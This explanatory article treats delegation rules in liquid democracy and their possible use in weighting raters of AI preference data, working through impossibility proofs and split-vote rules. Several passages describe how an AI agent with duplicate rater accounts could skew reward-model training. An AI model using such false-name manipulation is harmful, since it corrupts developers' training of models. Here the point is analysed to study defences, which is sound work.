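# Copy-Robust Delegation Rules and Duplicate AI Raters in Preference Aggregation

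## What are delegation rules, and which kinds of copying matter?

In liquid democracy, each participant chooses, issue by issue, whether to vote or pass their vote to somebody they trust. A delegation rule then determines how many votes each direct voter holds. Researchers have mostly studied these rules with political parties and other organisations in mind, but the rules could also be used in training AI models. Developers train models partly on the judgements of raters, which are people or AI systems that say which of two answers is better. If some raters could pass their votes to better-informed ones, a delegation rule would determine how much each remaining rater counts.

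Some delegation rules are called "copy-robust" because of how they treat a voter who could have delegated but instead votes directly, copying the ballot of the person who would have represented them. As published, these rules do not limit the weight an AI agent could gain by registering as a rater more than once.

### Liquid democracy in a group of raters

Six raters must choose the better of two answers, X and Y. Cleo and Dan read both answers, and Cleo votes for X while Dan votes for Y. Ben is short of time and delegates to Cleo, and Ana delegates to Ben. Delegation is transitive, so Cleo receives Ana's vote as well as Ben's and votes with a weight of 3, while Dan has a weight of 1. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) calls people like Cleo and Dan "casting voters" and people like Ana and Ben "delegating voters". Cleo is the representative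 of Ana and Ben.

The other two raters, Eve and Femi, delegate to each other and neither votes, so their votes don't count. The same happens when a chain of delegations ends in somebody who neither votes nor delegates. In LiquidFeedback, an open-source program for group decisions, a cycle loses votes only when nobody in it votes directly, because a direct vote suspends the voter's own delegation. If Eve votes after all, she votes with a weight of 2. For this reason Behrens (2015), who helped develop the program, calls the cycle a "nonexistent problem" for it in *Circular Delegations*. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) goes further and argues that cycles help, because any member who votes can use the votes of all the others.

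One remedy is to let each voter name several acceptable delegates in order of preference. Suppose Eve lists Femi first and Cleo second, while Femi lists Eve first and Dan second. Both votes can now reach a casting voter, but in more than one way. If Eve falls back on Cleo and Femi follows Eve, Cleo ends up with 5 votes and Dan with 1. If both fall back on their second choice, the count is 4 to 2. If Femi falls back on Dan and Eve follows Femi, it is 3 to 3, and X no longer wins. The result therefore depends on the delegation rule, even when everyone's opinion of the answers stays the same. According to *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2024), earlier simulations on many kinds of random network showed that one or two backups per voter almost eliminate lost votes.

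Researchers model this situation as a delegation graph. Each account is a point, with an arrow to every delegate the account holder accepts, numbered by rank. Casting voters have no outgoing arrows. An account with no path to a casting voter is isolated, and its vote is not counted. The delegation rule uses this graph to assign every other delegating voter to a representative, though some rules split a vote among several. A casting voter's voting weight is 1 plus the votes the rule assigns to them. Brill and colleagues also use relative weight, which is voting weight divided by the number of voters who are not isolated. Cleo's 5 votes out of 6 give a relative weight of 5/6.

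The graph is a snapshot taken once it is known who votes directly. In LiquidFeedback, most delegations are standing arrangements that people make before an issue comes up, and Grossi and Nitsche warn against inferring anyone's voting power from them. An account at the end of a single chain of 10,000 delegations could in principle cast 10,001 votes. But if every account in the chain has a 50% chance of voting directly, the one at the end casts about 2 on average, because when an account votes directly, the votes delegated to it are no longer passed down the chain.

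Brill and colleagues leave ballots out of their model to study delegation separately from vote counting. This makes the rules easy to apply elsewhere, including to weighting raters. It also means the graph contains only accounts, arrows and ranks, with no information about who controls each account.

### How ratings train a model

Developers ask raters for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The question, the two answers and the rater's choice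 make up one item of preference feedback. Raters can also be AI systems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters and AI feedback among the possible sources.

A reward model turns a large number of such choices into scores. Developers often build it from a language model, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r$ of an answer to a given question. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same question it sets

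$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either option. If A leads by 1 point, a rater prefers A with a probability of about 73 percent, and if A leads by 2 points, about 88 percent. Training uses the formula to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A and the data contain nothing else, the best-fitting lead is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points.

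Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore identify differences between scores but not their absolute level. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Anyone who can change the proportions in the preference feedback can therefore change the scores, and through them the model.

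### Ballots, accounts and answers

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, describe this kind of training as an election. The raters are the voters, the answers are the alternatives, and the training algorithm is the voting rule. In an election, a ballot, a voter or an alternative can be copied. The literature uses "copy" and "clone" loosely, so a guarantee about one kind of copying can be mistaken for a guarantee about another.

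In the first kind of copying, a voter copies someone else's ballot. Suppose the group is just Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and Ana lists Ben first and Dan second. The group uses breadth-first delegation, a rule that sends each vote along the shortest available chain. Ana is one step away from Dan and two steps away from Cleo, so Ana's vote goes to Dan. Ben's goes to Cleo, and the count is 2 to 2. Ben then learns that Cleo is voting for X and votes for X directly instead of delegating. Ana is now one step away from Ben, the preferred delegate, so Ana's vote goes to Ben. Ben holds 2 votes and Cleo 1, and X wins by 3 to 1. Together, Ben and Cleo have gained a vote, although no opinion has changed and nobody has opened an account.

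Brill and colleagues call this a copy-manipulation. A copy-robust rule prevents it by keeping the combined weight of a delegating voter and their representative unchanged if the voter votes directly instead. They proved that breadth-first delegation and several other natural rules are not copy-robust.

Duplicate accounts are a different kind of copying, in which one agent votes several times. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a majority vote in which one agent prefers A and two prefer B. The first agent creates two more identifiers, votes for A with all three, and wins by 3 to 2. Computer security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In a rating system, a single agent with enough accounts can move an average or a median to practically any value. In the example of the 100 raters, 50 extra accounts that all prefer B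 would turn the 75 to 25 split into a 75 to 75 tie and reduce the fitted lead from 1.1 points to 0.

A rule is false-name-proof if no agent ever benefits from using more than one identifier. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) uses the plain term for rules that withstand extra votes identical to the agent's own, as when somebody keeps refreshing a web page and picking the same option. It calls a rule "strongly false-name-proof" if it withstands extra votes even when they differ from one another, which is what most earlier work means by the plain term. An AI agent could cast either kind of extra vote, so a rating platform would want the strong version.

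Copy-robustness does not provide even the weak guarantee, as the three-person election shows. Every account in that election votes directly, so every standard delegation rule gives each one a weight of 1. Copy-robustness requires a rule to neutralise a delegating voter's switch to direct voting, but this election has no delegating voters, so the agent with three accounts still wins under a copy-robust rule. This happens because copy-robustness compares two delegation graphs that have the same accounts and differ in one account's role, whereas a duplicate account makes the graph larger.

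The third kind of copying adds an alternative and leaves the voters unchanged. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 12 voters. Five rank candidate $a_1$ first, four rank $b$ first and three rank $c$ first, so $a_1$ wins if only first places count. If a near-copy, $a_2$, joins the race and two of $a_1$'s five supporters slightly prefer it, $a_1$ keeps only three first places and $b$ wins with four. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a property called independence of clones to prevent this. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the set between them. The property requires that adding or removing a clone not change whether the set as a whole wins or whether any given candidate outside it wins.

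AI makes such clones easy to produce. Berker and colleagues mention Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, where a developer could enter a second version of a model with slightly different fine-tuning. Near-identical answers in preference feedback raise the same concern, and Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to them.

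Protecting a voting rule against cloned alternatives does not protect it against cloned voters. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices. It is independent of clones, and in the 12-voter example it elects $a_1$ whether or not $a_2$ runs. But an agent with 13 extra accounts could make $c$ win outright, with 16 of the 25 first places.

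### Where copy-robustness comes from

Users of LiquidFeedback had asked whether the program could accept a ranked list of delegates instead of a single one, as The Liquid Democracy Journal's *Editorial* (2015) recounts. In the same issue, *Preferential Delegation and the Problem of Negative Voting Weight*, by two of the program's developers, Behrens and Swierczek (2015), lists seven properties they expected of any such system and proves that no system has all seven. The sixth, "Equality of Direct and Delegating Voters", is an early version of copy-robustness. It requires that the final vote counts stay the same when a person votes directly by copying their delegates' votes, provided those delegates do not delegate further. Brill and colleagues later gave the requirement its present name and restated it in terms of voting weight, which makes it somewhat weaker. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin extended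 it to rules that split votes.

Behrens and Swierczek refer to *The Principles of LiquidFeedback*, a book they published in 2014 with Axel Kistner and Andreas Nitsche, for the reasons behind the sixth property. The book argues against any limit on passing delegations along. In its central example, 30 people have delegated to a voter named Alice, but 20 of those delegations hold only if she votes in person. Alice would rather leave the matter to Bob. If she delegates to him, she supports his position with 11 votes, her own and the 10 unrestricted ones. If she instead asks Bob by phone or e-mail how he will vote and enters the same vote herself, she supports it with 31.

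The developers feared that people who can get around the delegation system would have an unfair advantage. Some have the contacts to find out how a trusted colleague will vote, and others have the technical skill to bypass the system. According to the book, such people "could program automatic internet agents" to copy ballots among themselves outside the system and submit the results. Voters without those skills would lose influence, and the public could no longer see the real pattern of delegation. Alice might even be tempted to give Bob her password. When a reader suggested replacing delegation with published voting recommendations that everybody would copy by hand, the developers replied in The Liquid Democracy Journal's *Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer* that people who can program bots would go on as before, and only the rest would notice the change.

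So software agents that copy ballots were part of the argument from the start. But each agent submits the vote of an actual member, and Behrens and Swierczek wanted equality between members. To ensure that the members are real, the book requires as a precondition that every member of the group, and nobody else, have a vote in the system "with exactly one account". A political party can enforce this by checking identity cards against its membership list. Conitzer and Yokoo observe that many web applications require only a valid e-mail address, and a rating platform that did the same would have no list to check its accounts against.

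## Why can't whole votes be delegated anonymously, consistently and copy-robustly at once?

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved that a delegation rule that sends each vote whole to one representative cannot be anonymous, confluent and copy-robust at once. Confluence, the consistency requirement, means that votes reaching the same delegate must continue from there in the same way. In the model where the trade-off first came up, the conflict appears only when all three properties are required, although the abstract of their paper mentions only anonymity and copy-robustness. Brill and colleagues had already described a rule for each pair of properties. Under a stricter definition of copy-robustness, however, anonymity and copy-robustness conflict even without confluence.

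### The three requirements

Four raters from the earlier example are enough to show the problem. Cleo votes for X and Dan votes for Y. Eve lists Femi first and Cleo second, and Femi lists Eve first and Dan second. Eve's and Femi's votes can each end up with Cleo or Dan, so there are four possible assignments.

A rule is anonymous if renaming the accounts changes nothing except the names in the result. Formally, if $\sigma$ is any renaming and the rule sends voter $v$'s vote to $s$, then in the renamed graph it must send $\sigma(v)$'s vote to $\sigma(s)$. The platform may know who everybody is, as long as the rule doesn't use that information. In the four-person graph, swapping Eve with Femi and Cleo with Dan gives back the same arrows and ranks. An anonymous rule must therefore treat Eve and Femi symmetrically, so if one of their votes goes to Cleo, the other must go to Dan. Giving both votes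 to Dan would favour one half of the graph over the other, although the halves differ only in names.

Confluence depends on the path a vote takes as well as where it ends up. In Brill and colleagues' model, a rule chooses a path for every delegating voter, and it is confluent if each delegating voter has only one outgoing arrow across all the chosen paths. Femi's own vote and any votes delegated to Femi must then leave by the same arrow. This fits the idea that delegates decide what happens to the votes they receive. It also makes delegates easier to hold to account, because each has only one representative to monitor.

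For copy-robustness, let $w(c)$ be the voting weight of a representative $c$ while voter $v$ delegates, and let $w'$ stand for the weights after $v$ votes directly instead. The requirement is

$$w(c) = w'(c) + w'(v).$$

Brill and colleagues apply copy-robustness only when $v$'s vote goes to $c$ in a single step, which we call direct copy-robustness. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin apply it regardless of how many delegates are between $v$ and $c$, which we call general copy-robustness.

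### Three rules on one graph

*Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* (Kotsialou and Riley, 2018) calls depth-first delegation the standard approach. This rule follows a voter's first choice, then that delegate's first choice, and so on, backing up only when it reaches a dead end or somebody already on the path. Equivalently, it lists the ranks along each available path and picks the list that would come first in a dictionary. Eve has two paths, one straight to Cleo with the list (2) and one through Femi to Dan with the list (1, 2). The second list comes first, so Eve's vote goes to Dan. By the same reasoning, Femi's vote goes through Eve to Cleo, and the count is 2 to 2.

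Eve's vote passes through Femi to Dan, but Femi's own vote goes to Eve, so the rule is not confluent. Kotsialou and Riley object to such cases for a different reason. They find it hard to see why Femi's second choice should count for more than Eve's own.

Depth-first delegation has direct copy-robustness. Suppose a voter who delegates straight to a representative votes directly instead. Every path that ran through this voter now ends one step earlier. Dictionary order compares two paths where they first differ, and a path through the voter differs from one that avoids the voter before it gets there, so the missing last step makes no difference. In the earlier example, Ben and Cleo together gained a vote under breadth-first delegation when Ben voted directly. Under depth-first delegation, Ana's vote goes to Ben in either case, and Ben and Cleo have 3 votes between them before and after.

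Because depth-first delegation lacks confluence, a casting voter can lose by receiving a vote. This problem led Kotsialou and Riley to look for another rule. In a graph modelled on theirs, Ana lists Ben first and Cleo second, and Ben lists Gita first and Dan second. Gita abstains, so Ana's and Ben's votes go to Dan, who beats Cleo by 3 to 1. Gita then decides to delegate, listing Ana first and Cleo second. Gita's vote goes through Ana and Ben to Dan. But depth-first delegation now sends Ana's vote through Ben and Gita to Cleo, and Ben's through Gita and Ana to Cleo, because these longer routes start with two first choices. Dan has gained Gita's vote but lost Ana's and Ben's, so Cleo wins by 3 to 2.

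Breadth-first delegation, the rule they proposed instead, uses dictionary order only to choose between equally short paths. It sends Eve's vote to Cleo and Femi's to Dan, again for a count of 2 to 2. The votes don't cross, because if Eve's best path ran through Femi, it would have to continue along Femi's best path. Otherwise Eve's path could be improved too. Brill and colleagues proved that confluent rules of this kind never penalise a casting voter for receiving a vote.

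Direct copy-robustness fails here as it did with Ana and Ben. If Femi votes directly, Eve's vote moves from Cleo to Femi, so Femi and Dan together have 3 votes, whereas Dan had 2 before. This happens because a direct vote shortens the paths leading to the voter, and breadth-first delegation favors short paths. MinSum, a compromise that Brill and colleagues introduced, adds up the ranks along each path and picks the path with the lowest total. It is also confluent, but removing a step from a path lowers its total, so MinSum fails in the same way.

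In an eleven-account graph that Brill and colleagues use as an illustration, the three rules send one voter's vote to three different representatives. Depth-first delegation chooses a six-step path with ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4. Breadth-first delegation chooses a three-step path with ranks 1, 1, 3, and MinSum chooses a four-step path with ranks 1, 1, 1, 2.

Borda branching starts from the whole graph. It picks one outgoing arrow for every delegating voter, in such a way that all votes reach somebody who votes, and it makes the sum of the ranks of those arrows as small as possible. (The name comes from the Borda count, a voting method that also adds up positions in rankings.) Because each voter gets only one arrow, the result is always confluent. For Eve and Femi there are three possibilities:

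- Eve delegates to Femi and Femi to Dan, with a sum of 1 + 2 = 3.
- Femi delegates to Eve and Eve to Cleo, with a sum of 1 + 2 = 3.
- Eve delegates to Cleo and Femi to Dan, with a sum of 2 + 2 = 4.

Eve and Femi can't both have their first choice, since that would create a cycle. The first two options tie, and nothing in the graph distinguishes them. Brill and colleagues break such ties with a fixed priority list of all the accounts. The rule finds the first account on the list whose delegate's rank differs between the tied options, and chooses the option that gives that account its better-ranked delegate. If Eve is higher on the list, Dan gets both votes and Y wins by 3 to 1. If Femi is higher, Cleo gets both and X wins by 3 to 1. The winning answer depends on the order of the accounts on the list, so the rule is not anonymous.

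The list makes the rule directly copy-robust. Suppose Eve is higher on the list, so that Femi delegates directly to Dan, and Femi then votes instead. The best set of arrows for the new graph is the old set without Femi's arrow. If another set were better, adding Femi's arrow to it would give a better set for the old graph too, which is impossible because the rule had already chosen the best one. The added arrow cannot create a cycle, since Dan has no outgoing arrows. Everybody else's arrow therefore stays where it was, and the votes that used to flow through Femi to Dan stop at Femi. Dan had 3 votes before the change, and afterwards Femi has 2 and Dan has 1.

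| Rule | Eve's vote | Femi's vote | Cleo–Dan | Anonymous | Confluent | Direct copy-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | Dan | Cleo | 2–2 | yes | no | yes |
| Breadth-first | Cleo | Dan | 2–2 | yes | yes | no |
| Borda branching, Eve higher on the list | Dan | Dan | 1–3 | no | yes | yes |

### The proof that no rule has all three

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin's proof uses two symmetric graphs, and the four-person graph is the first. Suppose some rule has all three properties. Anonymity excludes the two assignments that give both votes to the same person. Confluence excludes the assignment that gives Eve's vote to Dan and Femi's to Cleo, because Eve's vote can reach Dan only through Femi, and would then have to go where Femi's vote goes. The only remaining assignment gives Eve's vote to Cleo and Femi's to Dan.

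Now suppose Femi votes directly. Dan had 2 votes, so Femi and Dan must have 2 votes between them afterwards. Their own votes already add up to 2, so Eve's vote must go to Cleo. The rule therefore has to give Eve's vote to the second choice when Femi, Cleo and Dan all vote and Eve lists Femi first and Cleo second.

This result is odd because Eve's first choice is available and voting. Most rules anyone would propose fail here, as breadth-first delegation did. The second half of the proof covers any rule that allows this result.

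In the second graph, Femi and Dan vote, and Eve and Cleo delegate. Eve still lists Femi first and Cleo second, while Cleo lists Dan first and Eve second. This graph is also symmetric, since swapping Eve with Cleo and Femi with Dan leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning excludes three of the four assignments, so Eve and Cleo must both get their first choice, with Eve's vote going to Femi and Cleo's to Dan. If Cleo then votes directly, Cleo and Dan must have 2 votes between them, as Dan alone did before, so Eve's vote cannot go to Cleo and must go to Femi.

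But this is the same situation as in the first half, where Femi, Cleo and Dan all vote and Eve lists Femi first and Cleo second. The rule has to send Eve's vote to Cleo if we start from the first graph, but to Femi if we start from the second. It cannot do both, because a rule receives only the current graph, with no record of who was delegating earlier.

In both halves, the voter who switches to direct voting had been delegating straight to Dan. As Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin point out, direct copy-robustness is therefore enough for the contradiction, so weakening the requirement to that version still leaves no rule that meets all the conditions.

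### The narrower result of 2022

Brill and colleagues had published a related impossibility result a year earlier, about what they call sequence rules. A sequence rule selects paths using only the list of ranks along each path and a fixed order of preference among such lists. Depth-first delegation, breadth-first delegation and MinSum are all sequence rules. Every sequence rule is anonymous, because a list of ranks contains no names. Borda branching is not a sequence rule, because Eve and Femi have the same two lists available, (2) and (1, 2), and it assigns them different ones.

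No sequence rule is both confluent and copy-robust. The proof uses a similar pair of graphs. A rule with both properties would have to rank the list (2) above the list (1) in the graph where the two delegating voters list each other first, but (1) above (2) in the graph where they list each other second.

The same paper shows that a sequence rule is confluent exactly when it meets two conditions. Adding the same first step to two paths must never change which of them the rule prefers, and the rule must never prefer a detour that ends with the same ranks as a path it could have taken directly. Depth-first delegation fails the second condition because it prefers (1, 2) to (2). Giving up confluence still leaves little choice, because depth-first delegation is the only copy-robust sequence rule that meets the very mild condition that, when two paths differ only in their last rank, the rule takes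 the one with the better last rank.

The 2023 theorem shows that no rule for assigning whole votes can be anonymous, consistent and copy-robust, even if it uses the whole graph. The 2022 theorem did not cover anonymous rules that use more of the graph than the ranks along a path, such as a rule that counts how many people accept each delegate. Borda branching fell outside that theorem because it uses the whole graph, which gave some reason to hope that a similar rule could work without a priority list.

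### When two requirements are already too many

Depth-first delegation no longer passes under general copy-robustness. In the four-person graph, it sends Eve's vote through Femi to Dan, who has 2 votes. If Eve finds out how Dan is voting and votes for Y directly, Femi's vote goes to Eve, Femi's first choice. Eve then has 2 votes and Dan has 1, so they have 3 votes between them instead of 2. Direct copy-robustness doesn't apply here because Eve was two steps away from Dan.

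Even without confluence, no anonymous rule for whole votes can be generally copy-robust if votes go only to people whom the arrows can reach. The proof above used confluence only to exclude the crossed assignments, and general copy-robustness excludes them on its own. If Femi's vote went to Cleo and Eve's to Dan, Cleo would have 2 votes. Once Femi votes directly, Eve's vote can reach only Femi or Cleo, so those two would have 3 votes between them, a change that general copy-robustness forbids. The same argument excludes the crossed assignment in the second graph, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

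The abstract's two-way trade-off therefore holds for general copy-robustness but not for direct copy-robustness. The general version is more relevant to a rating platform, because a rater must know how a representative voted to copy their ballot, but need not have named them as a delegate.

Both forms of the conflict depend on votes staying whole. In their 2025 reading list, *Liquid Democracy*, Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin describe the impossibility as a feature of the model in which each voter's weight goes to exactly one other person. A rule that may divide Eve's vote between Cleo and Dan can avoid the conflict.

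## How do split votes satisfy all three requirements?

Splitting votes resolves the conflict because a rule no longer has to choose between the two halves of a symmetric graph. In the four-person example, Eve and Femi list each other first, Eve lists Cleo second and Femi lists Dan second. A rule that can divide votes can split Eve's and Femi's votes equally between Cleo and Dan, favouring neither.

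Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin studied two rules that produce this division. They proved that the two rules always give the same result and are anonymous, confluent and copy-robust under definitions adapted to split votes. The adapted copy-robustness protects less than the original because it fixes only the combined weight of a voter and all their representatives, so a voter who sides with just one of those representatives can still gain.

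### Averaging over ties

A fractional rule assigns a number $A_{v,s}$ between 0 and 1 to each delegating voter $v$ and casting voter $s$. This is the share of $v$'s vote that $s$ receives, and the shares of each vote add up to 1. Every casting voter with a positive share is a representative of $v$. The voting weight of $s$ is their own vote plus all the shares they receive:

$$w(s) = 1 + \sum_v A_{v,s}.$$

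A branching is any choice of one arrow per delegating voter that gets every vote to somebody who votes. Borda branching picks one with the smallest sum of ranks and breaks ties with a priority list. Mixed Borda Branching drops the priority list. It keeps all the branchings that tie for the smallest sum and averages over them:

$$A_{v,s} = \frac{\text{number of least-sum branchings that take } v\text{'s vote to } s}{\text{number of least-sum branchings}}.$$

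One of the two tied branchings sends both Eve's and Femi's votes to Dan, and the other sends both to Cleo. Each vote therefore splits equally between Dan and Cleo, giving each of them a weight of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2.

The shares can also be unequal. Suppose Gita joins, and the three delegating voters form a circle in which Eve lists Femi first, Femi lists Gita first and Gita lists Eve first. Eve's second choice is Cleo, and Femi's and Gita's is Dan. One of the three must use their second choice to break the circle. If Eve does, all three votes go to Cleo, and if Femi or Gita does, all three go to Dan. The ranks sum to 4 in each case, so a third of each vote goes to Cleo and two thirds to Dan. Counting their own votes, Cleo has a weight of 2 and Dan has 3.

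A platform could also treat the shares as probabilities and draw one of the tied branchings at random. Brill and colleagues had suggested random rules to avoid favouring particular voters. But in the four-person example, a random draw would make either X or Y win by 3 to 1, with equal probability, while averaged weights always produce a 2 to 2 tie.

### A random walk along the arrows

Markus Brill described the other rule in 2018 and credited it to Vincent Conitzer, who also co-wrote the paper on false names with Yokoo. Imagine a token that starts at a delegating voter and follows arrows until it reaches a casting voter. At each delegating voter $u$, it picks an arrow at random, and an arrow of rank $c$ has a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^c$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. The probability of moving from $u$ to $v$ is

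$$P(u \to v) = \frac{\varepsilon^{c(u,v)}}{\sum_x \varepsilon^{c(u,x)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the delegates that $u$ accepts. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the token is ten times as likely to follow a first choice as a second choice, and a hundred times as likely as a third. The Random Walk Rule lets $\varepsilon$ shrink towards 0 and sets $A_{v,s}$ to the limit of the probability that a token from $v$ ends at $s$.

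In the four-person graph, the token follows a first choice with probability $p = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$. A token at Eve goes to Cleo with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it moves to Femi, and with probability $p$ it comes straight back to Eve, where everything starts again. If $x$ is the probability that Eve's token ends at Cleo, then

$$x = (1-p) + p^2x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{1+p} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}.$$

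This is about 0.524 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 0.502 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and it approaches ½ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. Femi's token ends at Cleo with probability $1/(2+\varepsilon)$, which also approaches ½, so the rule gives the same halves as before.

$\varepsilon$ cannot be set to 0 from the start, because the token would then move back and forth between Eve and Femi forever. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the token takes 101 steps on average to leave the pair. By then its starting point hardly matters, so both votes end up with the same split.

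### Why the two rules agree

The token's next step depends only on where it is now, so its path is a Markov chain. Each branching has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. The Markov chain tree theorem, which Leighton and Rivest published in 1986, states that the probability of getting from $v$ to $s$ equals the total weight of the branchings that connect $v$ to $s$, divided by the total weight of all branchings. Both totals include branchings that do not have the smallest sum of ranks.

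For these particular probabilities, the fraction becomes much simpler. Every branching has exactly one arrow out of each delegating voter, so the same denominators appear in every product and cancel. All that remains of a branching $B$ is $\varepsilon$ raised to its sum of ranks $c(B)$:

$$A^{(\varepsilon)}_{v,s} = \frac{\sum_{B \text{ connecting } v \text{ to } s} \varepsilon^{c(B)}}{\sum_{B} \varepsilon^{c(B)}}.$$

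The four-person graph has three branchings, with sums of 3, 3 and 4. Eve's vote reaches Cleo in one of the two with a sum of 3 and in the one with a sum of 4. The formula gives $(\varepsilon^3 + \varepsilon^4)/(2\varepsilon^3 + \varepsilon^4) = (1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, the same as the walk. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\varepsilon^4$ becomes negligible next to $\varepsilon^3$. In any graph, only the branchings with the smallest sum matter in the limit, and they all count equally, which is the definition of Mixed Borda Branching.

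Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin point out that Fita Sanmartin, Damrich and Hamprecht proved almost the same equivalence in 2021 for a machine learning problem in which an algorithm has labels for a few data points and must infer the rest from the links between points. Labelled points correspond to casting voters and unlabelled points to delegating voters. The 2021 paper showed how to compute the shares for a fixed value of its counterpart to $\varepsilon$, but the method's running time grows without bound as that value approaches 0. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin's main contribution is a way to compute the shares in the limit.

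### Computing the shares

Twenty separate pairs like Eve and Femi already have $2^{20}$ tied branchings, more than a million, so the algorithm counts them without listing them. It starts with a method that Delbert Fulkerson published in 1974 for finding a single least-sum branching.

Fulkerson's method assigns values to groups of voters. An arrow becomes "tight" when the values of all the groups it leads out of add up to its rank. The method first raises the value of Eve alone to 1, which makes the arrow from Eve to Femi tight. It then does the same for Femi, which makes the arrow back to Eve tight. Eve and Femi can now reach each other along tight arrows but cannot reach a casting voter, so the method treats them as a group and raises that group's value to 1. The arrow from Eve to Cleo has rank 2 and leads out of both Eve's own group and the pair, each with a value of 1, so it becomes tight.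 The arrow from Femi to Dan becomes tight at the same time. Both votes can now reach a casting voter, and the method stops.

The values assigned to the three groups of delegating voters add up to 3, the smallest possible sum of ranks. A branching has the smallest sum exactly when it uses only tight arrows and leaves each group with an assigned value once. Sending Eve's vote to Cleo and Femi's to Dan uses only tight arrows but leaves the group of Eve and Femi twice, so its sum is 4. Any two groups with assigned values are either separate or one inside the other, and there are at most $2n-1$ such groups among $n$ voters.

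The algorithm then works outwards from the smallest groups. For each member of a group, it counts the cheapest ways to bring all the other members' votes to that member. The matrix tree theorem turns this count into a determinant. For the circle of Eve, Femi and Gita, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with each voter's number of tight arrows within the group on the diagonal and a −1 for each of those arrows. Deleting Eve's row and column leaves a matrix with a determinant of 1, so there is one way to bring all the votes to Eve. The same is true for Femi and for Gita.

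After counting, the algorithm shrinks the group to a single point. Each tight arrow out of the group gets a weight equal to the count for the voter it starts from, and the algorithm adds the weights of arrows that lead to the same place. The circle becomes a point with a weight of 1 towards Cleo and 2 towards Dan. When a group contains smaller groups, the algorithm repeats the count with the shrunken points and multiplies the results. The counts are proportional to the time a long walk inside the group spends with each member. In an example from the paper, the walk spends three times as long in one subgroup as in another, so the algorithm triples the counts in that subgroup.

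In the end, only the outermost groups and the casting voters are left. The algorithm computes where a walk among them would end, which gives a split of ⅓ and ⅔ for the circle. Everybody in an outermost group gets the same split, so Femi and Gita each give a third of a vote to Cleo, whom neither of them listed.

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin's bound on the running time for $n$ voters simplifies to $O(n^7\log^3 n)$. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of voters multiplies the bound by 128. The last stage accounts for most of the bound because it may require computing on the order of $n^2$ determinants of matrices with numbers as large as $n^n$. The bound rules out exponential growth, but it describes the worst case, and the paper reports no timings for realistic graphs.

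### The requirements for split votes

The definition of anonymity barely changes for split votes. If $\sigma$ renames the accounts and $A'$ is the result for the renamed graph, then $A_{v,s}$ must equal $A'_{\sigma(v),\sigma(s)}$. The Random Walk Rule meets this requirement because its probabilities depend only on ranks, so each walk in the original graph has an equally probable counterpart in the renamed one.

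Confluence is harder to adapt. With whole votes, it means that a delegate passes on every vote by the same arrow. With split votes, Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin ask for a random route for each delegating voter that gives the right shares. If a route from $u$ passes through $v$, it must have the same chance of ending at $s$ as a route that starts at $v$:

$$P(u\text{'s route ends at } s \mid \text{it passes } v) = P(v\text{'s route ends at } s).$$

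The proof uses routes that visit everybody in an outermost group before leaving it. Half the time, Eve's vote goes to Femi, back to Eve and on to Cleo, and the other half, it goes to Femi and on to Dan. It always passes through Femi, and from there it has an even chance of reaching either representative, just as Femi's own vote has. Routes taken directly from the tied branchings would not work, because Eve's vote would go straight to Cleo in one branching and through Femi to Dan in the other. Whenever it passed through Femi, it would end with Dan, whereas Femi's own vote ends with Dan only half the time. The longer routes can be constructed in the same way in any graph, because the walk among the outermost groups is again a Markov chain.

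This version gives up part of what made confluence attractive. With whole votes, each delegating voter had only one representative to monitor. Eve now has two, including Dan, whom she never listed.

For copy-robustness, let $S_v$ be the set of all of $v$'s representatives. As before, $w$ stands for the weights while $v$ delegates and $w'$ for the weights after $v$ votes directly. The requirement is

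$$\sum_{s\in S_v} w(s) = w'(v) + \sum_{s\in S_v} w'(s).$$

It applies no matter how many delegates are between $v$ and the representatives, so it generalises the stricter of the two whole-vote versions.

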